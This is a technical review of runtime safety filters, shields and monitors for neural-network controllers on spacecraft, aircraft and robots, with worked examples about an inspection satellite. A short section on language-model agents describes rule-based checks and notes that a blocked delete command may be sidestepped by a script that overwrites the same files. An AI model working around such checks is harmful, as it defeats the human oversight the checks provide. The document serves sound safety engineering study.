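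Finding h is harder for more complicated vehicles. According to Hsu and colleagues, existing methods tend to work only for restricted classes of systems and scale poorly. Engineers can instead compute the largest possible safe set by solving a game against the worst disturbances, much as on the grid but with continuous states. If the result is smooth enough, it also provides a control barrier function. But the computation required grows exponentially with the number of state variables, and the standard numerical method can handle no more than about six. An inspector that moves in three dimensions already needs six for position and velocity, and its attitude adds more. Neural networks can approximate the solution for larger systems, but a filter that relies on them alone has no safety guarantee.

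Each additional safety rule adds a constraint to the quadratic program. Several constraints can conflict and leave no permitted command at all.

### What these filters have in common

Hsu and colleagues show that a wide range of safety filters have the same three parts: a monitor that checks the proposed command, a fallback policy that can keep the vehicle safe afterwards, and an intervention rule that changes the command if it fails the check. The inspector's shield also has these parts.

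| Filter | What the monitor checks | Fallback | Intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backup switching | Whether the next state is in the recoverable set | The backup controller | Hands control to the backup |
| Shield on the grid | Whether every possible next state is in the winning region | Braking | Replaces the command, or removes it from the list |
| Control barrier function | Whether h is at least zero and falls no faster than allowed | The command that raises h fastest or lowers it least, here full braking | Sends the nearest permitted command |

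A single theorem covers all filters of this form, under two conditions. First, a command may pass the monitor only if the vehicle has not already failed and the fallback could still keep it safe after the command, for every disturbance within the assumed bounds. Second, whenever the fallback's own command would pass, the command the filter sends must pass too. If the fallback's command passes at the start, the fallback remains available and the vehicle stays safe, as with backup switching, even if the filter never uses the fallback.

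The theorem also helps explain why the probabilistic shields allowed both shortcuts. The shields evaluated each shortcut as if the network would act as safely as possible afterwards, but they didn't enforce this at the next one, so the network could use almost the whole 2 per cent limit each time.

### Timid and stuck controllers

Critics object that safety filters push machines toward being safe but useless, like a robot vacuum cleaner that never moves. Robot navigation researchers call the extreme case the "freezing robot" problem. Hsu and colleagues recall that early self-driving prototypes would take the off-ramp after failing to find a safe way to merge onto a moderately busy highway.

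The shield on the grid can also leave the inspector stuck. If the inspector starts at rest in cell 4 and thrusts, it reaches cell 3 at 0.25 m/s. There it has to brake, and it comes to rest in cell 2. From then on the shield permits only holding position, so the inspector never reaches cell 1 to photograph the target.

One cause is the pessimistic assumption that the thruster may stick. If engineers could rule out a stuck thruster, the inspector could coast from cell 3 to cell 2 and brake into cell 1, arriving three steps after leaving cell 4. Some filters relax their assumptions during operation, for example after observing how nearby people or vehicles behave. Hsu and colleagues warn that this usually loses the guarantee of safety for all time, unless designers make further assumptions about that behaviour.

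The coarse grid is another cause. At 9 metres and 0.3 m/s, the inspector needs only 2.25 metres to stop, but after rounding, the shield places it in cell 3 at 0.5 m/s, a state that counts as lost. Finer cells and speed steps would enlarge the winning region, though halving both would roughly quadruple the number of states. Other methods enlarge the safe set during operation by combining fallback plans that the vehicle has already found.

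The safety rule also doesn't require progress. Engineers can add a liveness rule, which requires something desirable to happen eventually, such as reaching cell 1. Synthesis then also removes states from which reaching the goal can no longer be guaranteed. Suppose the inspector can also back away from the target by one cell, which takes two steps from rest to rest. It can then retreat from cell 2 to cell 3, thrust, and brake into cell 1. The whole approach takes six steps instead of three, but the inspector is no longer stuck.

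A liveness rule of this kind doesn't make the network pursue the goal. Georgescu and colleagues' shields keep the goal achievable, but the network can hold its position forever without breaking a safety rule. Under mild assumptions, Carr and colleagues can ensure that the vehicle eventually arrives, but they can't say how many steps it will take. Liveness rules can also require new assumptions. The mine pump can't be guaranteed to clear high water eventually if methane might stay forever, so Georgescu and colleagues had to assume that the methane repeatedly clears for two steps in a row.

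Networks can be even more cautious without a shield. In the submarine game, Georgescu and colleagues compared their adaptive shield with two methods that train the network to follow the oxygen rule. All three methods followed the rule when the oxygen ran out faster than expected. The networks with the adaptive shield scored 58.8 points on average, while the other two methods averaged 20.0 and 22.5, although the shielded networks' scores varied widely between training runs.

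Designers can also train the network to take account of the filter. Hsu and colleagues describe a project that included the filter's measure of safety in the training reward, after which the filter intervened less often. Such training doesn't remove the limit that Heck and colleagues proved. When engineers accept some risk, a shield that always keeps the risk within the accepted level may have to block controllers that would have been safe without it.

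## Tests of learned controllers under safety filters

Proofs about safety filters apply to a model of the vehicle. Tests can show how much extra fuel and time a filter requires, and how well it works with noisy measurements and slow computers. *The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program* (Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues, 2025) describes STARS, a three-year programme of such tests that the US Air Force Research Laboratory ran.

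In the STARS design, a neural network flies an inspection satellite and a filter checks each command. The filter enforces up to 14 rules at once. Engineers wrote most of them as control barrier functions and added a backup switch for rules that don't fit this form, such as a limit on total fuel. An operator on the ground can choose which trained network to use, change the filter's limits, or send scripted commands that override the network.

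### Inspection in simulation

Dunlap, Bennett and colleagues (2024), in *Run Time Assured Reinforcement Learning for Six Degree-of-Freedom Spacecraft Inspection*, simulated a 12 kg satellite that controls its position and attitude. It starts at rest 50 to 100 metres from its target and has to view nearly all of 100 points on the target's surface while they are sunlit. The network takes in 26 numbers, has two layers of 256 nodes, and outputs new thrusts and torques every ten seconds. The filter runs every second because its barrier conditions assume continuous time.

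The collision rule is the inspector's braking rule in three dimensions. Other rules protect the battery, limit temperature and keep the camera away from the Sun. Another requires the satellite to always approach on a course that would not hit the target within 500 seconds if the thrusters stopped working. The inspector would break this rule when it is 8 metres from the keep-out surface and closing at 0.5 m/s, because it would reach the surface in 16 seconds.

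Dunlap and colleagues trained ten networks with the filter on and ten without it. Each network then flew the same 100 test cases under the conditions it had trained in.

| Measure | No filter | Filter |
|---|---|---|
| Time with any rule broken | 4.7% | 0.2% |
| Time above the speed limit near the target | 4.2% | 0.001% |
| Time on a course that would drift into the target | 1.0% | 0 |
| Time with the camera too close to the Sun | 0.5% | 0 |
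| Time with the collision rule broken | 0.14% | 0 |
| Time above 5 m/s along an axis | 0 | 0.06 to 0.08% per axis |
| Total speed change from thrusters, a measure of fuel | 10.9 m/s | 15.9 m/s |
| Duration of the inspection | 3,031 s | 3,264 s |

Both groups typically finished the inspection. The filtered group used 46 per cent more fuel, about three times as much torque and 8 per cent more time, but it broke rules for about 7 seconds per inspection instead of about 144. Rule-breaking time is a poor guide to the number of crashes, because a crash ends the simulation and so adds very little to it.

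The filtered satellites sometimes exceeded 5 m/s, although the unfiltered ones never did. Dunlap and colleagues attribute the remaining violations to conflicts between rules. The other speed limit tightens near the target and allows 5 m/s only beyond about 620 metres from it. The filtered satellites almost never broke that limit, so nearly all of the excess speed must have occurred beyond that distance.

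When no command satisfies every rule, this filter may relax any rule except the collision rule. Each relaxed rule adds a penalty that grows with the square of its shortfall, and all these rules have the same weight. But the shortfalls are in different units, such as metres per second and degrees, so the choice of units helps determine which rule gives way, regardless of which matters most. Designers can correct this by changing the weights.

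*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Scalable Multiagent Spacecraft Inspection* (Dunlap, Hamilton and Hobbs, 2024) studies several satellites sharing an inspection task. It compares six ways of training, with ten networks for each and the safety filter always on. With three satellites, every version completed every inspection. With one satellite, even the networks trained to work alone succeeded only about 90 per cent of the time. The study didn't test these networks without the filter, so the results don't show how many collisions it prevented.

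STARS and researchers at Stanford also proved that a network for docking in two dimensions, running without a filter, always docks from anywhere in a bounded region and never hits the target too fast. Hobbs and colleagues call this state of the art, though the network had few inputs and outputs and the motion was fairly simple.

### Drones in place of satellites

Orbital tests are expensive, so the programme built a laboratory in which small drones imitate satellites. A computer simulates the orbital motion, scales it down to fit a cage, and commands a drone to follow it. In *Demonstrating Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance for Spacecraft Inspection*, Dunlap, Hamilton and colleagues (2024) trained 20 networks without a filter and chose four for these flights.

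In the first six experiments, the network and filter received the simulated position, and the drone only made the result visible. Three of these experiments were then repeated with the drone's measured position fed back to the controller. All nine flights began from the same simulated starting point, so they are demonstrations and give no failure rate.

Two of the first six flights used the same network, once without the filter and once with it. The filter often intervened to enforce speed limits, which drew the satellite into a slightly smaller orbit. The filtered flight used 10 m/s less delta-v but did not view all the points. In the six-degree-of-freedom simulations, however, the filtered group used more fuel. A filter's effect on performance therefore depends on the task, the rules and how the network was trained, and no single percentage applies to other satellites.

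To test the collision rule, the group replaced the network with a conventional controller that steered straight at the target. When the filter used simulated positions, it kept the simulated satellite at the required distance of 10 metres, but the real drone went slightly inside that limit because the filter did not have its actual position. When the filter used measured positions, both the simulated satellite and the drone went inside the limit.

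The vehicles then settled around the 10-metre boundary instead of continuing to the target. This happened because h is negative outside the safe set, where the barrier condition requires it to rise, which pushes the vehicle back. This correction limits the damage from a small error but doesn't help a vehicle that has already hit something. Dunlap and colleagues suggest a version of the filter that allows for disturbances in advance.

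Measured positions also made the network's thrust commands chatter, and after about one orbit of the target the simulated satellite's path drifted towards a wall of the cage. A second filter, which the laboratory uses to protect its drones, intervened to prevent a crash, and the drone left the satellite's path until that path moved away from the wall. This happened with the inspection filter both off and on.

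In the second case, two safety layers ran together. The inspection filter used a model of a satellite in orbit, and the laboratory filter used a model of a drone in a room. Each enforced rules the other lacked. The outcome was harmless, and Dunlap and colleagues recommend changing the scale to keep the path away from the wall. That would avoid the conflict in this laboratory but would not test how the two filters should share control.

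Another test in the programme used human operators instead of a network. At the Georgia Institute of Technology, they turned a test platform with a joystick while a filter kept the platform's sensor from pointing into a forbidden cone. The result supports the claim that a filter can work without information about the type of controller it is checking.

### Computing time

A filter must finish its calculation before the next command is due. It may miss that deadline on processors built to survive radiation, which are often a decade or more behind ordinary ones. Dunlap, Hamilton and colleagues (2024), in *Space Processor Computation Time Analysis for Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance*, ran two inspection networks and several filters on three commercial Jetson boards and on the Unibap iX10, a processor that tolerates some radiation. They estimate the task needs at most ten commands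 a second, which leaves 100 milliseconds for each.

The fastest filter used barrier functions that engineers had worked out beforehand. On the iX10, this filter and a network together typically took about 0.15 milliseconds, and 2 milliseconds in the slowest of tens of thousands of cases. On two of the Jetson boards, they typically took 2.4 to 4.6 milliseconds and at most 15. The Jetson boards ran Python and the iX10 ran C++, so the comparison reflects software as well as hardware. Hobbs and colleagues later put the maximum for most configurations "well below 2 milliseconds" on both kinds of processor, which does not match the Jetson measurements.

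On the smallest Jetson board, the filter alone once took 148 milliseconds to correct a random command. That missed the deadline, but the inspector would travel only about 7 centimetres in that time.

Filters that apply the barrier condition to the predicted state at the end of each period caused much longer delays, because they usually require a slower, nonlinear solver. On the iX10, this solver typically finished within about 15 milliseconds, but in the worst cases it was still running when the test cut it off at 60 seconds. The inspector would have travelled 30 metres by then. Dunlap and colleagues think a better-tuned solver could reduce these times, and they recommend the faster filter for now.

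The longest observed time is not a proven maximum. The tests covered six rules about position and speed but left out those about attitude, temperature and power. They also did not include a radiation-hardened processor, which long missions in harsh orbits need.

### Learning to depend on the filter

A filter can help a network learn. In the six-degree-of-freedom study, networks with the filter inspected almost all the points from the start of training, because the filter prevented the crashes and empty batteries that would have ended the practice runs. Networks without the filter inspected very few points early in training. By the end of training, both groups could do the task.

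A network trained with a safety filter may never learn to avoid danger by itself. Suppose one network starts braking the inspector at 10 metres, and another never brakes. With the control barrier filter on, the inspector doesn't cross the keep-out surface in either case. If the reward counts only photographs and crossings, the second network has no reason to start braking. Without the filter, it flies the inspector across the surface at 0.5 m/s. Training can discourage reliance on the filter by subtracting a little reward each time the filter intervenes.

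Hobbs and colleagues report that in an earlier study from their group, networks came to rely on the filter to take over in riskier states unless the reward reinforced safe behaviour, for example by penalising interventions. This is a good reason to include such a penalty, though they give no figure in their summary for how much more often a dependent network would fail without the filter.

The six-degree-of-freedom study had no such penalty. Its training algorithm also recorded the network's own command even when the filter had replaced it. If an unsafe command led to a good outcome because the filter intervened, the algorithm could credit the unsafe command. A network trained this way is likely to become dependent on the filter, but Dunlap and colleagues never switched the filter off for the networks that had trained with it. Their figure of 0.2 per cent therefore describes the network and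 filter together.

A learned controller that depends on its filter may act unsafely when the filter fails, works from a wrong position, or has some of its rules turned off. STARS has an interface that lets operators turn off individual rules during a mission. Dependence can also slow the filter. On the Jetson boards, the filter finished sooner when the network's commands were already safe.

### Tests in flight

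All the STARS results above come from simulation or the laboratory. The InnoCube satellite provides evidence from orbit, but its safety layer, the Safety Cage, is simpler. It only compares telemetry with limits and doesn't calculate whether the next command is safe, so these flights did not test a filter like the one in STARS.

The network also had other protection. In the first tests, operators commanded the satellite live while it passed over a ground station, for about 12 minutes at most. Later tests ran unsupervised from a command list, but safety and power constraints limited each to 15 minutes. Fault-handling software ran in the same module as the cage.

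Djebko and colleagues compared the network's pointing with simulations and with the satellite's conventional controller. Using only the gyroscope, they measured how far the satellite turned from a starting attitude they had set. This is a fair way to compare two controllers, but it doesn't measure absolute pointing accuracy or how well the cage protects the satellite.

An earlier European project planned to let a network adjust a conventional controller's commands on the satellite OPS-SAT. According to Djebko and colleagues, full control by the network was tested only in simulation and on the ground. Learned controllers have also flown the X-62A, a modified F-16 with safety pilots on board, and moved an Astrobee robot inside the International Space Station.

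### Several layers at once

The STARS inspection simulations put all the rules into one filter, which searches for a single command that satisfies them all. When the battery runs low, the same calculation that turns the solar panels to the Sun also accounts for the distance to the target. On the invented inspector, separate programs handle these two dangers, and neither has information about the other's next action. The simulations had no separate safe mode that could switch off the thrusters and no sensor restart that could interrupt the filter's measurements.

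Dunlap and colleagues simulated groups of up to five satellites, but they assumed that the safety layers would work together, and every satellite had working thrusters. The rule for preventing collisions between two inspecting satellites depends on both braking. With the simulated thrusters, two satellites closing at 1 m/s need 3 metres to stop relative to each other if both brake, and 6 metres if only one does. If one enters safe mode and inhibits its thrusters when they are 4 metres from contact at that speed, the other cannot brake in time to prevent a collision, even if its own filter works correctly.

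## Where learned components break the assumptions

If a verified safety layer can stop every dangerous command, engineers may not need to verify the learned controller at all. Cofer (2020) makes this case for aircraft in *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*. Certification requires evidence that software does what its requirements state and nothing else. Engineers usually provide this evidence by tracing the code back to the requirements, but nothing in a neural network's code corresponds to a requirement. Cofer therefore relies on a safety layer to keep the network's unexpected behaviour from affecting safety.

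Testing alone is not a realistic substitute. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network* (2022) states that conventional verification of an autonomous controller may take hundreds of billions of hours of testing. A thousand aircraft flying around the clock would need more than 11,000 years to complete just 100 billion hours.

The argument for relying on the safety layer has five premises:

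1. The layer has a good enough estimate of the vehicle's state.
2. The layer's model covers the real system, including its faults.
3. A safe action always exists.
4. The layer acts in time.
5. The layer has the last word, so no other program undoes its command.

The conclusion follows if all five assumptions are true, but the proofs for backup switching and safety filters do not establish them. Learned components make the first four harder to satisfy. The fifth depends mainly on the vehicle's other safety layers.

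### A network that supplies the state estimate

The inspector's collision override has so far used a distance sensor that reads at most 0.3 metres too long. Suppose a neural network now estimates the distance from camera images, and glare from the target's solar panels makes the estimate 2 metres too long. The override takes over at a reading of 7.57 metres, but the inspector is really 5.57 metres from the keep-out surface and needs 6.25 metres to stop, so it crosses the surface at about 0.16 m/s. The override's software has no bug, and its proof is still correct for a sensor that reads at most 0.3 metres too long.

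A shield that relies on a perception network inherits that network's errors, even if the controller it checks is a simple conventional program. Cofer (2023), in *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, calls perception a strength of machine learning but also the hardest part to verify, because the networks are large and their requirements are hard to write.

Networks that estimate a spacecraft's position and orientation from images are improving. Church and Nikolian (2026), in *Vision Foundation Models with Synthetic-Only Training for Monocular Spacecraft Pose Estimation*, trained theirs only on synthetic images and tested it on two standard sets of laboratory images. The mean rotation error was 1.17 degrees under diffuse light and 1.56 degrees under a lamp that imitates the Sun, compared with 1.75 and 2.66 degrees for the best earlier results they knew of.

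However, a safety proof needs the largest error, which can be very large even when the mean is low. If 99 images each give an error of 1 degree and one gives an error of 57 degrees, the mean is also 1.56 degrees.

### An aircraft that taxis by camera

Collins Aerospace demonstrated its safety architecture on an aircraft that uses a camera to taxi. A neural network estimates the aircraft's distance from the centre line, and the steering follows this estimate. To produce unsafe behaviour, Collins deliberately trained the network badly. It trained one version only on afternoon images and ran it at noon, and trained another only on morning images and ran it at 4 p.m.

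Three monitors estimate the same distance without using the network. The preferred monitor adds up velocity readings from GPS. A second uses conventional image processing to find the centre line and takes over if GPS is unavailable or less accurate. If neither works, an inertial monitor adds up acceleration readings. A fourth monitor checks whether the camera images resemble the network's training data, which helps the aircraft resume normal taxiing after an intervention.

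A selector chooses the estimate with the highest confidence, and a contingency manager then orders normal speed, slow speed or a halt. The team generated both programs from formal specifications, with proofs of correctness. Slowing down shortens the stopping distance and gives the estimates time to improve. This avoids some unnecessary halts, which are a risk because an aircraft standing on a runway is itself a hazard.

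The monitors intervened and kept the aircraft safe with both badly trained networks. The demonstrations were run under chosen conditions, so they don't give a failure rate, but they show that a safety layer can contain a network that fails outside its training conditions if the layer has another way to measure the state.

Cofer also asks whether engineers can always build monitors and backups that are easier to verify than the network. For taxiing they can, because GPS and conventional image processing also provide the aircraft's position. Doing so would be harder for a network that looks for debris on the runway, because GPS gives no information about debris. In a later collision-avoidance demonstration with a deliberately defective network, the other aircraft's position came from ADS-B, the radio signal aircraft use to broadcast their positions. That makes the safety layer independent of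 cameras, but an aircraft without a working transmitter would be missing from its data.

### Errors with a shared cause

The Collins monitors use different methods, but they are not fully independent. The image-processing monitor resets the GPS monitor's position, and the inertial monitor starts from the best estimate of the other two. If the image-processing monitor detects a painted edge line instead of the centre line, the reset can put the same error into the GPS monitor. The inertial monitor may start from that error too, in which case all three would agree on the wrong position.

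A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose two safety layers each miss one danger in 1,000. If their misses are independent, both layers miss the same danger with probability

10⁻³ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁶.

Suppose instead that a tenth of each layer's misses have a cause that affects both, such as glare in a shared camera. The shared cause alone makes both layers miss with probability 10⁻⁴. The other misses coincide by chance with a probability of only about 8 × 10⁻⁷. Together, the two layers therefore miss about one danger in 10,000, a hundred times as many as in the first calculation. A third layer that uses the same camera would hardly help, because the glare would affect it too.

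Separate sensors remove some shared causes of failure. *DeSimplex* (Hovakimyan, Wang and Wang, 2025) describes a version of backup switching in which the trusted side has its own perception, planning and control. The high-performance side uses data from all sensors, while the trusted side uses only reliable ones. On the inspector, the override could have its own laser rangefinder, so that glare in the camera would no longer mislead it.

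### Allowing for a known error

Engineers can also keep the camera and build its possible error into the filter. Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, add an error margin to the barrier condition. Suppose the inspector's speed reading is exact and its distance reading is wrong by at most ε metres. The filter then treats the inspector as ε metres closer than the reading:

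−2v(a + u) + γ(h − 2aε) ≥ 0.

Here h is the barrier function calculated from the reading. When the reading is 8 metres and 0.5 m/s, and γ is 0.2 per second, the filter without a margin responds to a "no thrust" command by braking at 30 per cent of full strength. With the margin, and ε at 0.3 metres, it brakes at 42 per cent. The general version also covers errors in speed and other variables, and its margin can grow with the size of the command.

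The proof holds only while the error stays within the assumed bound. Dean and colleagues note that machine learning research usually focuses on mean errors instead. For one class of learned estimators, they derive an error bound that shrinks as the number of training examples near a given state increases. Engineers can use this bound to decide where they need more images, but it does not automatically apply to deep networks.

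The group tested the method on a simulated Segway, a two-wheeled vehicle that has to balance. A learned estimator, trained on 800 labelled images, estimated the vehicle's position and tilt from a camera. The vehicle left the safe set with a standard safety filter but stayed inside when the filter included a margin for estimation errors of up to 0.2. The largest reported error in that run was 0.201, so it appears to have slightly exceeded the assumed bound even though the vehicle stayed safe.

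The theorem also requires upper limits on how fast certain terms in the barrier condition change. Dean and colleagues estimated these limits from points on a grid, so they may have missed the steepest change if it lies between two points.

### Bounds from past errors

Conformal prediction, the statistical method behind Shojaei's recovery deadline, can set an error limit from data. Engineers could fly 99 approaches with a precise reference sensor, record the largest distance error in each and set ε at the 95th smallest. The largest error in the next approach would then have at most a 5 per cent chance of exceeding ε. To reduce this chance to one in a million, they would need at least 999,999 approaches.

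The guarantee lapses if conditions change, for example if the Sun is lower or the target has lost a solar panel.

A safety layer can itself change these conditions. Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues simulated a small robot that follows a taxiway by camera (*Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, 2025). For each image, their method produces a set of possible positions and headings, and the shield permits only steering commands that are safe for all of them.

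But the shield also changes where the robot goes, so the images it encounters no longer follow the distribution of the calibration images. Scarbro and colleagues therefore do not claim to have established the safety guarantee they wanted. They suggest collecting new calibration data with the shield on and repeating the process, but leave to future work whether this restores the guarantee.

The perception guarantee also applies to each image separately. If each set has a 95 per cent chance of containing the true state and errors are independent, there is a 79 per cent chance that at least one of 30 sets misses it. Recording the largest error in each approach, as in the inspector example, avoids this problem because the limit then covers the whole approach.

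### Unfamiliar input and learned monitors

A safety layer's model must include the faults that can occur. Engineers can list ways in which a conventional distance sensor fails, such as freezing or going silent, but they can't list every image that will make a vision network fail. Many designs therefore add a monitor for input unlike the training data.

*GPU-Accelerated Astrodynamics World Models for Spacecraft Rendezvous and Proximity Operations* (2026) uses a world model, a network that predicts how a scene will develop. The network's training data did not include a second visiting vehicle. When a docked Dragon spacecraft appeared in the images, the predictions differed from the actual images in the area around it. The monitor raised an alarm when a score based on this difference crossed a threshold. It classified 98 per cent of 45 approaches correctly, 20 of which included the extra spacecraft.

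This is a good early result, but 45 approaches are too few to show a very low error rate. At 95 per cent confidence, one error in 45 is compatible with a true error rate of about 10 per cent.

*Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (2025) gives a formula for how much test runs can show about a safety filter. If about 3,000 independent runs produce no failure, engineers can be 95 per cent confident that at least 99.9 per cent of runs are safe. The test runs have to start from the same distribution of states as runs in operation.

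Monitors can also check whether a perception network is making errors on a given input. The network's confidence score is not enough to detect these errors. *TRIM* (2026), a study of monitors for three-dimensional object detection, notes that detectors can be wrong with high confidence. If a detector misses an object completely, there may be no output for that object for the monitor to check.

Some monitors therefore examine activations, the intermediate values inside the network. *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (2026) warns that activations can look normal even when the detector fails, in which case a monitor that reads only activations misses the failure too. Its method adds information from a separate general-purpose vision model, which helps only if that model does not fail on the same images.

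False-alarm rates can also change between the data used to set a monitor's threshold and the data used to test it. In *RESCUE*, the robot manipulation study, a learned failure monitor had a target false-alarm rate of 5 per cent but an actual rate of 26.5 per cent. The monitor was still good at ranking failed runs above successful ones, so its scores were useful despite the poorly set threshold. Another monitor, which measured disagreement between repeated outputs of the robot's network, had a false-alarm rate of 2.3 per cent.

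### When the shield permits nothing

A filter can send a safe command only if one exists. Conflicting rules can exclude every action, as in the mine that Georgescu and colleagues studied, and so can uncertain perception, even when the rules don't conflict.

Suppose the inspector is moving at 0.25 m/s and its camera can't distinguish cell 1 from cell 2 on the shield's grid. In cell 2, the shield permits braking. In cell 1, the inspector is moving too fast to be sure of stopping, so the shield permits no command. Because no command is permitted in both cells, the shield's list of permitted commands is empty. Braking is still the best choice, but engineers have to add it as a default for such cases.

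Scarbro and colleagues measured this effect for the taxiing robot, using sets with a 95, 99 or 99.5 per cent chance of containing the true state. Raising this chance made the robot less likely to leave the taxiway or turn too far, but it also made the sets larger and left the shield with no permitted action more often. At 95 per cent, the robot could complete its task more often than with a shield that assumed perfect perception. At 99 and 99.5 per cent, it completed the task less often because it was very likely to get stuck.

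They also prove a limit for a robot that has perfect perception and never gets stuck. If the shield permits only actions with a risk of at most λ, the chance of failure within n steps is at most 1 − (1 − λ)ⁿ. At λ = 0.1, the strictest setting they tested, this limit is 96 per cent after 30 steps. The actual risk may be much lower, but the theorem alone gives little assurance over a long run.

A filter can also avoid an empty list by relaxing the safety condition and penalizing violations, as the filter in the STARS inspection simulations did for every rule except the collision rule. Dean and colleagues note that such a filter does not necessarily enforce safety. A small violation may do little harm, but the original proof no longer rules out crossing the safety boundary.

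A taxiing robot can halt and call an operator, but the inspector needs 25 seconds to stop from full speed, so engineers must make sure it has a safe default before its position becomes uncertain.

### Repeated errors and late alarms

Persistence reduces false alarms much less in a learned monitor. Suppose one checks camera images ten times a second and raises a false alarm on one check in 10,000. Its persistence is three, and it makes 36,000 checks an hour. If the errors are independent, the rate of false trips is

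36,000 × (10⁻⁴)³ = 3.6 × 10⁻⁸ per hour,

or about one in 3,000 years.

Successive images are nearly identical, however, so an error on one image makes an error on the next more likely. Suppose each error is followed by another with probability 0.9, while the overall error rate stays at one in 10,000. There are still 3.6 errors in an average hour, but they come in runs with an average length of ten, which makes 0.36 runs an hour. A run reaches three errors with probability 0.9², or 0.81. The rate of false trips is therefore

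0.36 × 0.81 ≈ 0.3 per hour,

or about one every three and a half hours.

To bring this down to one a year, the engineers would have to raise the persistence to 78 checks. That takes 7.8 seconds, and the inspector travels 3.9 metres in that time. They would do better to use a second sensor with different errors.

Perception networks also take time to run. On a small Jetson computer, one pass through Church and Nikolian's network took 133.8 milliseconds, longer than the 100 milliseconds between checks in this example. Their best accuracy came from three trained versions of the network, each applied to four rotations of the image. Running those twelve passes one after another would take about 1.6 seconds, during which the inspector would travel 0.8 metres. An engineer who relies on the published accuracy therefore can't also rely on the single-pass time.

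Some dangers also become unavoidable before any monitor is likely to raise an alarm. When the robot in *RESCUE* carried on, each monitor's alarm came too late in more than half of the runs that allowed a comparison. But with one of the robot networks, an alarm at a random time would also have come too late in about 73 per cent of recoverable failures. The chance to recover often ended early, so the late alarms don't prove that the monitors were slow.

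In such cases, it can help to keep recovery possible for longer, for example by slowing down. If the inspector approaches at 0.25 m/s instead of 0.5 m/s, it needs only 1.56 metres to stop, a quarter of the distance. Collins applied the same principle by letting the monitors slow the aircraft before halting it.

### Retraining after verification

Conventional verification assumes that the software stays the same, but developers often want to improve a network after deployment. According to Cofer, the developers of the ASTM standard for runtime assurance want regulators to accept updates to a complex function without recertifying the whole vehicle. The proof for the inspector's filter supports this for updates to the controller, because it holds whatever the controller commands.

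After retraining the perception network, engineers have to measure its error bound again, since the new network may fail on images that the old one handled well. They may also have to adjust any monitor that reads the network's activations, which retraining changes.

A new controller can also invalidate the error bound of an unchanged perception network by taking the vehicle along a different path. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) studies a related problem, in which a car's planner uses a conformal limit on how far a pedestrian may stray from a predicted path. If the car starts to drive more aggressively, the pedestrian may react differently, and the old limit no longer applies.

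Their solution adds a margin at each update, based on how much the car's plan changes and how strongly the pedestrian can react to that change. A similar calculation could work for the inspector. Suppose the old limit on distance error is 0.3 metres, the new controller's path differs by at most 2 metres, and engineers can prove that the error changes by at most 0.1 metres per metre of path difference. The new limit is 0.3 + 2 × 0.1, or 0.5 metres, so the override has to engage 0.2 metres earlier.

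The hard part is proving how sensitive the error is to the path. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues assume known limits on how fast the car's and pedestrian's motions can change. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) uses a similar approach to keep barrier function guarantees valid across an update. According to *Conformal Policy Control* (2026), the difference between old and new data is hard to measure in practice, especially for high-dimensional data such as images.

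Each update also requires new test runs. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues use a version of the guarantee that allows separately for an unlucky set of calibration runs. With a 5 per cent limit on failures and 95 per cent confidence in the calibration, their formula needs about 600 runs before it gives a usable limit.

Checking the network itself is still useful when there is a safety layer. In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020) used a flight simulator to search for failures of a Boeing taxiing network. They then used the results to retrain the network, which eliminated several kinds of failure and improved overall performance.

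Cofer describes a formal analysis of another Boeing network, designed to avoid other aircraft. The network always turned away from an aircraft flying in the same direction closer than 2,750 metres, but it did not turn away from an oncoming aircraft at the minimum distance. Engineers who find such a fault on the ground can correct it before the aircraft has to rely on its safety layer.

### Language-model agents

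A language-model agent uses a language model to choose actions such as running a program or sending a message. The inspector's shield needs only distance, speed and a short formula for how thrust changes them. No comparably compact model can predict what a computer command will do, because the command's effects can depend on the files, other programs and people involved. Developers therefore often use rule-based checks, such as lists of permitted tools, blocked commands and actions that need human approval. These checks can enforce clear limits, but they usually don't calculate whether the agent can still avoid harm later. A rule that blocks a delete command, for example, may not stop a script that overwrites the same files. Developers can add a learned monitor, but false alarms accumulate over long tasks, so *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) defines the false-alarm risk as the chance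 of at least one alarm during a safe sequence. If each step has an independent false-alarm rate of one in 1,000, this risk is 39 per cent for a 500-step task. Monitoring is easier when the agent has only a few possible behaviours. *Language-Conditioned Safe Trajectory Generation for Spacecraft Rendezvous* (2025) assumes this for a system that turns written commands into spacecraft trajectories, so a simple statistical check can flag commands unlike those the system supports.

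## How separate safety responses conflict

A safety layer protects a vehicle only if no other program undoes its commands. In the toy model of the inspector, the model checker found that safe mode can switch off the thrusters before the collision override has stopped the vehicle. Adding distances and times to the example shows how this happens even though every layer works as designed.

### A collision with every layer working

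Suppose the inspector is 10 metres from the keep-out surface and closing at 0.5 m/s, with the network commanding no thrust. The inspector's attitude sensor then freezes, although the inspector still points the right way. The safe-mode monitor signals because it no longer has a valid attitude reading.

| Time | Distance | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 10 m | Safe mode starts and inhibits the thrusters |
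| 5 s | 7.5 m | The collision monitor signals and the override commands full braking, but the thrusters don't fire |
| 7.5 s | 6.25 m | Last moment at which full braking could still stop the inspector in time |
| 20 s | 0 m | The inspector crosses the surface at 0.5 m/s |

Without the sensor fault, the override would have braked from 7.5 metres and stopped the inspector 1.25 metres short of the surface.

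Both responses did what their specifications required. The override commanded full braking as soon as the inspector came within the switching distance, and safe mode inhibited the thrusters, turned the solar panels to the Sun and kept radio contact. Neither specification covers an inspector that enters safe mode while moving towards its target.

### What counts as interference

Two safety responses interfere when one blocks, undoes, triggers or invalidates the other. The interference is harmful if the vehicle breaks a requirement that one of the responses meets when it acts alone. Engineers can check for this by simulating each response alone and then both together, from the same starting state. In the inspector example, the override alone prevents the inspector from crossing the surface. Safe mode alone meets its own requirement, which covers power, temperature and radio contact but not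 position. When both act, the inspector crosses the surface.

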